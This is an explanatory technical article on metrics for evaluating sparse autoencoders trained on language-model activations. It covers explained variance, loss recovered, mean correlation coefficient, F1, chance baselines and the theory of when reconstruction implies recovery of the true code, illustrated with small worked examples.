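# Metrics for evaluating sparse autoencoders: reconstruction, code recovery and feature absorption

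## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its reconstruction is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, the larger network represents every input token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE writes the activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as French text or words that begin with S.

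Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say SAEs were designed for open-ended discovery of what a model represents, and prefer supervised methods when the concept is already known. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses SAEs to study transcripts of worrying behaviour and to monitor other transcripts, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026). But by December 2026 its interpretability team had moved away from decomposing whole models and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

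SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses. Training therefore rewards an SAE for reconstructing the activation accurately and for using few directions, both of which can be measured without labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE evaluations, that most work on better SAEs has used the same two quantities to measure progress.

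### Activations as sparse sums

Here, a feature is a concept or direction that the studied network uses. A latent is one unit of the SAE, which may or may not track a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, which obscures the need for an evaluation to test whether latents track features.

The usual motivation for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis. A layer whose activations have $n$ entries has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. According to the hypothesis, networks store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active on any one input. An activation $x$ is then approximately a sparse sum:

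$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $x_0$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $z_i \ge 0$ is how strongly direction $i$ is present. The number of directions $m$ is much larger than $n$, but most of the $z_i$ are zero.

In the formula, the directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$ form the dictionary, which is the same for every input. The strengths $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ form the sparse code, which varies by input and shows which directions are active and how strongly. An SAE can learn the right dictionary but still compute the wrong codes.

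Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that units can respond to unrelated concepts even when a network has enough dimensions for all its features, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions without any superposition. However, SAEs do not strictly need the hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful in its own right.

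### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a code from the activation, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. In the basic design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues take as their baseline, the two steps are:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

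The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with the activation measures how far the activation points in the row's direction. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each result up or down. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent fires only when its shifted result is positive. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one per latent, are the dictionary directions $d_i$. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ serves as the offset $x_0$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction.

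Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths in the code, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty is meant to reduce the number of non-zero entries. It uses the sum of the strengths because the count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. Designers usually fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise, halving the strengths and doubling the directions' lengths would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

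Because the substitute penalty grows with strength, it pushes the SAE to underestimate the strength of every active latent, an effect called shrinkage. In the simplest case, given by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, there is one latent with a true strength of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, and the loss is smallest when the SAE reconstructs that strength as 1/2.

Classical dictionary methods search for the best code separately for each input, which is too slow for the number of activations a language model produces. An SAE's encoder instead computes the code in a single pass through one matrix and one ReLU. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the encoder as an approximation to that search and argue that the search becomes hard to approximate when dictionary directions overlap strongly. A poor code can therefore come from a weak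 encoder as well as from a poor dictionary.

Most later designs change how the SAE decides which latents may fire. Six of them recur in the evaluation literature:

- L1-penalised ReLU is the design above, in which $\lambda$ controls sparsity indirectly.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on strength.
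- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complex input can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passing outputs above it unchanged and setting the others to zero.
- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the losses of nested prefixes of its latents (the first $m_1$, the first $m_2$ and so on), so each prefix must rebuild the activation alone and general concepts tend to settle in the early latents.
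- Matching pursuit has no separate encoder: it picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left.

### Measuring the reconstruction

The most direct measure is the mean squared error, the first term of the loss averaged over many activations:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Its size depends on how large the activations are, which differs between models and between layers. Explained variance removes that dependence by dividing by the total variance of the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on synthetic data, define it as:

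$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \mathbb{E}\,x \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0. The definition varies slightly across papers. Chaudhry and colleagues put the variance of the error in the numerator, which ignores any error that is the same on every input. Shrinkage produces errors with a constant part, so their version can give the same SAE a higher score.

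Both measures treat all parts of the activation alike, although a small error in one direction may matter more to the language model than a large error in another. Loss recovered addresses this by running the model. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction at one layer, lets the rest of the network continue, and records the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In the notation of Karvonen and colleagues:

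$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the cross-entropy of the unmodified model, $H^{*}$ is the cross-entropy when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the cross-entropy when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Loss recovered is not comparable between papers that use different baselines for 0%. Suppose the untouched model has a cross-entropy of 3.0, the spliced model 3.35 and the zeroed model 10.0. Loss recovered is then 6.65/7, or 95%. Chaudhry and colleagues replace the activation with the batch average instead of zeros, because later layers normally receive nothing like a vector of zeros, and using one exaggerates the damage. If the model with the average spliced in had a cross-entropy of 6.5, the same SAE would score 90%.

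These scores are hard to interpret without L0, the average number of latents active per input. For example, Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates data onto perpendicular axes, as a baseline and treat each axis as a latent. PCA reconstructs every activation perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions in the activation, so its code is not sparse. Any SAE can also improve its reconstruction by activating more latents per input. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs at different sparsity levels and compare the curves of reconstruction against L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0 values from 20 to 200, since many other scores also change with sparsity and a gain at a single setting may reflect only a difference in sparsity. Researchers also need to match width and training compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues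 gave the baseline SAEs 50% more latents because their own design took up to 50% more compute to train.

### A worked example

Suppose a data source has two features. Feature A points along the first of two axes and feature B along the second. Each is present half the time, independently of the other, and always with strength 4. The activations (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) therefore occur equally often. Their average squared length is 16 and their mean, (2, 2), has squared length 8, so the total variance is 16 − 8 = 8.

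Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and the decoder bias is zero. One SAE has a latent for A and a latent for B. Shrinkage makes each latent's value 3 when the true value is 4, so the squared errors on the four activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2. A second SAE has the same two latents and a third that points along the diagonal between them. Only the diagonal latent fires on (4, 4), so shrinkage affects one latent instead of two, and the squared error there falls from 2 to 1.

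| | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.75 |
| Explained variance | 0.875 | 0.906 |
| L0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average training loss | 7 | 6.08 |

The SAE with three latents wins on every row. Its dictionary even contains both true directions. Yet its code is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, because the latents for A and B both fall silent exactly when A and B occur together. A comparison of reconstruction at matched L0 would not catch this, since the extra latent improves both quantities at once. (The alternative definition of explained variance would put the first SAE at 0.938 instead of 0.875, a bigger difference than the one between the two SAEs.)

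Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case of adding more latents of this kind. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent. The code would identify the activation but explain nothing about how it is composed. They conclude that a good curve of reconstruction against L0 is necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. This seems right if a good SAE is one with a readable code, but a code that only identifies activations might work perfectly well for someone who only wanted to compress them.

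### Codes and labelled concepts

We can therefore test separately whether an SAE rebuilds the activation, whether it finds the true code, and whether some latent matches a human-labelled concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and likewise advise keeping reconstruction separate from recovery of a known reference.

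Researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder has recovered the true code only when they know the ground truth, which in practice mostly means using synthetic data. They usually summarize recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average similarity between true features and latents after the best one-to-one matching. For language models, they use labels as a substitute for the ground truth.

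The basic tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels directly on activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and predicts that the concept is present when the sum passes a cutoff. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation and easy to extract, but not that the SAE has a separate latent for the concept.

In k-sparse probing, researchers train a classifier on only the $k$ latents most related to a label. Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by the difference between their average activation on positive and on negative examples, then fit a logistic regression to the top $k$. They use 35 yes-or-no tasks, including identifying the profession described in a biography and the language of a document, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples each. They test $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on $k$ = 1, where a high score means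 that a single latent is nearly enough to predict the label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, select latents in much the same way and score the probe by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so it does not depend on a cutoff.

A simpler test trains nothing and treats the latent itself as the classifier, counting any non-zero activation as a yes. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are right. Recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. F1 is their harmonic mean:

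$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a latent cannot get a high F1 by firing on every input or by firing only on a few clear cases. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute these scores for each latent against the true feature it matches best, then average over latents.

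In the worked example, the two-latent SAE has a precision, recall and F1 of 1. In the three-latent SAE, the latent for A never fires without A, so its precision is also 1. But it fires on only one of the two activations that contain A, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The latents for B and for the diagonal have the same scores. These scores reverse the ranking from the reconstruction table. Low recall of this kind is also characteristic of feature absorption, in which a general latent does not fire because a more specific one includes its direction.

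Labels exist for professions, languages and first letters, but for few of the other concepts that a language model may represent. The supervised scores therefore cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

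## How agreement with a known sparse code is measured

Synthetic data provides known ground-truth features, but an SAE learns its latents in an arbitrary order, so latent 1 need not correspond to feature 1. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) therefore pairs latents with features before averaging their similarity.

### Pairing latents with features

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute a similarity between every true feature and every latent. This gives a table with one row per feature and one column per latent.
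2. Take the absolute value of every entry.
3. Choose pairs so that no feature and no latent appears twice and the total similarity is as large as possible.
4. Average the similarities of the chosen pairs.

The third step is the hardest, because even 16 features and 16 latents can be paired in about 21 trillion ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

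The rule for choosing pairs can change the score a great deal. Take two features and two latents with these similarities:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Feature B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs A with latent 2 and B with latent 1, for an average of 0.80. A greedy method starts with the largest entry, 0.9, and pairs A with latent 1, which leaves B with latent 2 and an average of 0.50. If latents can be matched more than once, both features go with latent 1 and the average is 0.85, although latent 2 is left unmatched.

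The gaps between rules are usually smaller in real tables. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two of these rules on pairs of SAEs that differed only in random initialization. The average cosine with the nearest latent was only slightly higher than the average under one-to-one matching, and the two rules disagreed where a latent's nearest counterpart was already matched to another latent. Greedy matching deserves more suspicion because it can only lower the score. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, allow a greedy approximation when the numbers of features and latents differ, although the Hungarian algorithm can also handle unequal numbers.

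### From separating signals to evaluating SAEs

MCC comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover separate source signals from recordings that mix them, such as individual voices from several microphones. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the metric to *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016). Hyvärinen and Morioka mixed 20 artificial signals with a neural network and scored several recovery methods by the mean correlation between the true sources (after a fixed transformation) and the estimates. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), another ICA paper, describes the matching step in full.

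The metric ignores order, sign and scale because the recordings cannot determine them. The recordings stay the same if two sources swap places along with their mixing directions, if a source doubles while its direction halves, or if a source and its direction both change sign. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a paper on whether repeated training runs produce the same SAE, adopts MCC for the same reason. It counts two dictionaries as equivalent if their directions agree up to order and scaling.

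Ignoring the sign of the cosine is questionable for SAEs. Most SAEs allow only non-negative strengths, so a latent that points exactly away from a feature can never add that feature to the reconstruction, yet the absolute value of its cosine with the feature is 1. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, therefore keep the sign when they match directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps it for SAEs and drops it only for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary.

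Other variants share the name:

- *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses Spearman's rank correlation, which gives full marks to any estimate that rises and falls with the true source, even along a curve.
- *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) notes that several recent implementations use a squared version. Squaring turns a correlation of 0.7 into 0.49.
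- *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) drops the one-to-one rule and gives each concept its most correlated latent. It picks the latent on training data and measures the correlation on test data, which guards against picking a latent that fits by luck.

MCC is also the usual abbreviation for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between two yes-or-no variables and is common in work on classifiers. The two measures are easy to confuse because the Pearson correlation between two variables that take only the values 0 and 1 equals their Matthews coefficient. But the Matthews coefficient doesn't involve matching features or averaging over them.

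### Scoring the codes and scoring the directions

The similarity in the first step can compare activation values or directions. Code MCC uses activation values. For each pair, it takes the Pearson correlation, over many inputs, between the true strength $z_i$ of feature $i$ and the value $\hat{z}_j$ of latent $j$:

$$\text{code MCC} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left|\mathrm{corr}(z_i, \hat{z}_j)\right|$$

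Dictionary MCC uses the cosine between the true direction $d_i$ and the latent's decoder column $w_j$, both of length 1:

$$\text{dictionary MCC} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left|d_i^{\top} w_j\right|$$

In both formulas, $M$ is the best matching and $q$ is the number of pairs, which equals the number of features or the number of latents, whichever is smaller. Code MCC tests the encoder's output, while dictionary MCC tests only the decoder, so it would be the same if the encoder were random.

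ICA similarly evaluates the sources and the mixing separately. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses MCC to compare the recovered sources with the true ones and the Amari distance to compare the mixing.

O'Neill and colleagues report both kinds of score and call both MCC. Song and colleagues use the dictionary version, as do Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The formulas also differ slightly, because O'Neill and colleagues use Pearson correlation for dictionary vectors as well. Pearson correlation first subtracts each vector's average entry, which in effect removes one dimension. This hardly matters in 768 dimensions, but in two dimensions almost any pair of directions would have an absolute correlation of 1.

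The two SAEs in the earlier worked example, where features A and B are each present half the time, show how far the scores can diverge. The two-latent SAE scores 1 on both versions, because shrinkage changes only the scale. The three-latent SAE also has a dictionary MCC of 1, since its decoder contains both true directions. But its latent for A fires on only one of the two kinds of input that contain A, and the correlation between the two is:

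$$\frac{0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.1875}} \approx 0.58$$

The correlation is the same for B, and no other pairing does better, so the code MCC is 0.58. A researcher who looked only at directions would call the two SAEs equally good.

Code MCC and dictionary MCC together can still miss a serious fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes a control SAE whose decoder directions are shuffled among the latents. Each latent still fires on the same inputs, and the decoder still contains the same set of directions, so neither MCC changes. But the reconstruction is ruined, because each latent now adds the wrong direction. The fault goes undetected because each score is computed with its own matching, and the two matchings need not agree. Using one matching for both scores would expose it.

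For trained SAEs, the two ways of matching usually seem to lead to similar conclusions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched SAEs from three training runs on an image model, first by decoder cosine and then by each latent's average activation on 50,000 images. On each of three consistency measures, the competing methods ranked the same under both matchings. However, the experiment had no ground truth, and rankings can stay the same even if many individual pairs change.

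### What the average conceals

MCC gives every pair the same weight. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, base firing probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.0005, so one feature can fire hundreds of times as often as another but count equally. Song and colleagues found that SAEs recover frequent features better than rare ones, so an SAE may capture most of the features active on a typical input and still have a mediocre MCC. Breaking the score down by feature frequency, as Song and colleagues do, fixes this problem.

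A few failures barely affect MCC because it is an average. If 4,096 pairs all have a similarity of 0.95 and 40 of them drop to 0.1, MCC falls by less than 0.01. This matters if the lost features are ones that somebody wanted to monitor.

The MCC averages only over matched pairs, so true features without a partner do not affect it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are true features. The average then covers 4,096 pairs and leaves out the other 12,288 features. This convention is sensible for comparing SAEs of the same width, but an MCC of 1 does not mean that an SAE has found every feature. Chanin's "perfect oracle", an artificial SAE with exactly the first 4,096 true directions and their true strengths, scores 1 although it lacks three quarters of the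 features.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for code MCC using hand-built encoders, so any misleading score had to come from the metric and not from training. An encoder that kept only one of ten factors still scored 1.0.

MCC can also be too low when several latents share a feature. In another of their tests, each factor could be recovered only by combining a group of codes. The score was about 0.85 with two codes per factor and 0.65 with ten, although no information was missing. Feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one, has a similar effect. If four latents each cover a quarter of a rare feature's occurrences and never fire together, each correlates with the feature at about 0.5, and code MCC counts only one of them. Whether the low score is unfair depends on the purpose, since someone who wants one latent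 per concept would consider it correct.

Both versions are harder to interpret when the true features are correlated. For dictionary MCC, the problem is overlap between directions. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.8, a latent exactly halfway between them has a cosine of 0.95 with each, so a latent that mixes the two features scores almost as high as an exact copy of either. Such overlap is a concern in small experiments. With 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, the average feature has a cosine of about 0.67 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust their directions to reduce overlap, and the average nearest-neighbour cosine in their 768-dimensional benchmark is 0.15.

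Code MCC can be misleadingly high when features occur together. Suppose a parent feature is present on half of all inputs and its child on half of those. A latent that tracks only the child has a correlation of 0.58 with the parent. Joshi and colleagues proved that even an encoder that mixes every factor into every code has an MCC that approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. In their experiments, such encoders scored as high as 0.97.

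### The score expected by chance

An SAE with random directions does not score zero. In $n$ dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is approximately:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

The exact value is about 0.29 in 8 dimensions and 0.03 in 768. Matching then raises the score because it selects the best pairs from a large table.

O'Neill and colleagues and Song and colleagues both run small experiments with 16 features in 8 dimensions. With 16 random latents, the average feature has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with its nearest latent, and one-to-one matching can't exceed that average. Assigning each feature in turn the best latent still free gives about 0.58, and the best matching is at least that good. Random directions would therefore have a dictionary MCC of around 0.6. The L1-penalised SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiment scored 0.63, so by this calculation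 their score is weak evidence that they learned anything about the true directions.

The same score is much further above chance in the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 features, so the chance score is at most about 0.15.

The chance level is easy to measure directly. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports the matched cosine for two random dictionaries of the same size next to its results. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) also compares its decoder directions with random vectors.

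For code MCC, chance depends mainly on the number of inputs. Joshi and colleagues tested a representation made of pure noise and found a score of 0.83 when there were as many codes as factors and half as many codes as inputs. They advise against relying on MCC once the number of codes, $m$, exceeds about a tenth of the number of inputs, $N$. They also derive that the chance score grows roughly as:

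$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{N}}$$

Under this formula, the number of inputs matters more than the ratio of codes to inputs. For 4,096 latents, it gives about 0.18 on 500 inputs and 0.02 on 60,000. Sparse codes probably need more inputs than the formula implies, because it assumes that the correlations are roughly normally distributed. For example, a feature that occurs once in the sample correlates perfectly with any latent that fires only on that input. An experimenter with a data generator can lower this chance level by producing more inputs, but more data would not lower the chance level of dictionary MCC.

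### Nearest latents, uniqueness and F1

Some researchers skip the one-to-one matching and use mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* credits to Sharkey and colleagues (2022). For each of the $m$ true directions, MMCS takes the cosine with the nearest latent, and it then averages over the true directions:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

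*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this test to a language model with deliberately sparse layers. The ground truth is the set of vectors that the model's own neurons read and write, so the test needs no synthetic data.

MMCS averages over all true features, so it penalises an SAE for features it lacks, which MCC does not do when the SAE is too narrow. But one latent can count as the match for several features, and extra latents can never lower the score. In the two-by-two table above, MMCS is 0.85 and would still be 0.85 without latent 2.

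A related approach counts the features whose nearest latent passes a cosine similarity threshold. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) requires a cosine of 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. No training setting in that study recovered more than 4% of the features on average, although the median nearest cosine, which averaged between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the setting, could suggest partial recovery.

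The result depends heavily on the threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAEs with each other rather than with a ground truth, uses 0.7 as its main threshold. This is lenient, because a latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with both. The paper's preferred measure counts only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each member is the other's best match. In the two-by-two table, A and latent 1 are such a pair, while B has no mutual partner.

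Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score called uniqueness to detect duplicates. They find the nearest true feature for each latent, count the distinct features found, and divide by the number of latents. In the two-by-two table, both latents are nearest to A, so uniqueness is 0.5. Uniqueness does not depend on how near the nearest feature is, so it is only useful alongside a second score. If 4,096 random latents were each nearest to a random one of the 16,384 features, uniqueness would be about 0.88.

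F1 against the ground truth reflects the inputs a latent misses, unlike these scores for directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to a feature by decoder cosine and compute F1 from when the latent fires, so the score depends on the encoder, the decoder and whether they correspond. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents would sharply lower F1 but leave both versions of MCC unchanged.

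The precision and recall behind F1 also separate two kinds of error that code MCC merges into one number. In the three-latent SAE, the latent for A has perfect precision but low recall, so its only error is failing to fire when it should. Code MCC can completely miss the opposite error, firing when the feature is absent. If a latent's value is always the true strength plus 1, the correlation is perfect, but the latent fires on every input, so its precision only equals the feature's frequency.

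F1 ignores activation strength, so a barely active latent counts as much as a strongly active one. It also does not detect duplicates. If ten latents all tracked the same feature perfectly, their mean F1 would be 1, but their uniqueness would be 0.1.

The best setting for a given kind of SAE can depend on whether it is scored by F1 or dictionary MCC. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs and found that in four of the designs F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, because latents that fire too often lose precision. Dictionary MCC levelled off or rose gently over the same range. Chanin treats both as valid measures of different qualities, but F1 is more relevant for identifying which features are active on a given input, because dictionary MCC does not depend on when a latent fires.

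## Proofs and small models: when good reconstruction implies the true code

Under certain conditions, an SAE that reconstructs its training data perfectly must have found the true dictionary and the true codes. Trained SAEs meet few of these conditions, and when the conditions fail, a wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the true one.

### When only one sparse code fits

The proof depends on a property of the dictionary called the spark condition. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. The dictionary satisfies the condition at sparsity $k$ if two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same activation:

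$$D z = D z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'$$

Two $k$-sparse codes differ in at most $2k$ entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent. This requires the activation to have at least $2k$ dimensions. With that many dimensions, random directions almost always satisfy the condition.

The three-latent SAE from the earlier worked example violates the condition at $k = 2$. Its latents for A and B, each at strength 4, produce the activation (4, 4), but so does the diagonal latent alone at strength 5.66. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, although only one is the true code.

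Song and colleagues apply a uniqueness theorem from the literature on dictionary learning to SAEs. Suppose that two dictionaries, $D$ and $D'$, have the same number of directions and both satisfy the spark condition at $k$. Suppose also that both reproduce the same activations exactly, each using $k$-sparse codes. If the activations cover enough combinations of features, then:

$$D' = D P \Lambda, \qquad z' = \Lambda^{-1} P^{\top} z$$

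The matrix $P$ reorders the directions and $\Lambda$ rescales them. Neither change affects MCC, so if $D$ is the true dictionary, an SAE with dictionary $D'$ has code MCC and dictionary MCC both equal to 1.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Every activation must be a noiseless sum of at most $k$ features, and the SAE must have exactly as many latents as there are features. The reconstruction error must be zero, since the theorem gives no guarantee if it is only small. The theorem also requires $k \binom{m}{k}^2$ suitably chosen examples, which is 940,800 for 16 features with 3 active at a time, but more than $10^{130}$ for 16,384 features with 20 active.

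Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations in 8 dimensions from 16 random directions, with 3 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents. TopK SAEs had a dictionary MCC of 0.97, while standard L1-penalised SAEs had 0.63, about what random directions would score.

The test may have favoured TopK, because the true strengths came from a normal distribution, so half were negative. A ReLU latent cannot output a negative value, so a standard SAE would need two latents per feature and had only one. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof does output negative values, and the trained version avoided this problem if it did too. The TopK SAEs also used the true value of $k$, which nobody knows for a language model.

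### Agreement between training runs

Without a ground truth, researchers can still check whether two training runs produce the same dictionary. Song and colleagues propose the pairwise MCC (PW-MCC), the dictionary MCC between two SAEs trained on the same data from different random initializations. If both SAEs had learned exactly the true dictionary, they would agree perfectly.

In the test with 16 features, PW-MCC rose during training along with dictionary MCC and ended at a similar value. The two scores diverged when the number of latents did not match the number of features. These results are for TopK SAEs on data with 8 active features:

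| Features | Latents | Dictionary MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents, several latents matched the same feature well, and different runs produced different sets of these latents. The averages also cover different numbers of pairs, since dictionary MCC includes only the best 80 matches and PW-MCC includes all 160 latents.

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of about 0.80, compared with a chance level of roughly 0.15 for that many directions in 768 dimensions. The researchers chose each design's settings to maximise PW-MCC, so this figure is the best result of a search. Agreement also depended on frequency, with an average cosine between matched latents of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

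Matched latents with similar directions seemed to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and rate how similar the explanations were within each matched pair. The average rating was 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below 0.11.

Song and colleagues use PW-MCC as a stand-in for dictionary MCC when the true dictionary is unknown. Low agreement between two SAEs of the right width shows that at least one is wrong. High agreement doesn't show that both are right, because two runs can learn the same wrong dictionary if it gives a lower training loss than the true one.

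### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

An SAE with the true dictionary still has to compute the codes. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, cannot recover every sparse code exactly. They use the term "amortisation gap" for how far the encoder falls short of the best possible search.

The theorem assumes that there are more features ($m$) than activation dimensions ($n$), that at least two features can be active together, and that a good enough search could recover the codes. The proof considers the matrix $C = W_{\text{enc}} D$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $j$, at strength 1, adds to latent $i$ before the ReLU. When feature $i$ occurs alone, latent $i$ must output the feature's strength, so $C_{ii} = 1$. When features $i$ and $j$ occur together at strength 1, latent $i$ receives $1 + C_{ij}$ and must still output 1,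 so $C_{ij} = 0$. This holds for every pair, so $C$ must be the identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $C$ maps codes through an $n$-dimensional activation, so its rank is at most $n$. Since $n < m$, no encoder can meet all the requirements.

For example, suppose three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two are active at once, with non-negative strengths. Each activation then has only one possible code, which a simple search would find. Now suppose the encoder's rows are the three directions. Feature 1 alone, at strength 1, gives (1, −0.5, −0.5) before the ReLU and (1, 0, 0) after it, which is correct. Features 1 and 2 together, both at strength 1, give (0.5, 0.5, −1) before the ReLU and (0.5, 0.5, 0) after it, so the correct latents fire, but at half the strength they should. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case but double the strength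 of every feature that occurs alone.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, not the size of errors on typical inputs, which can be small. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) proves that a linear map and a ReLU can approximately recover non-negative sparse codes with high probability. The result requires nearly perpendicular directions, suitable biases and features that occur independently, and the guarantee is stronger for sparser codes. Independence is the least realistic of these requirements for language, where many concepts tend to occur together.

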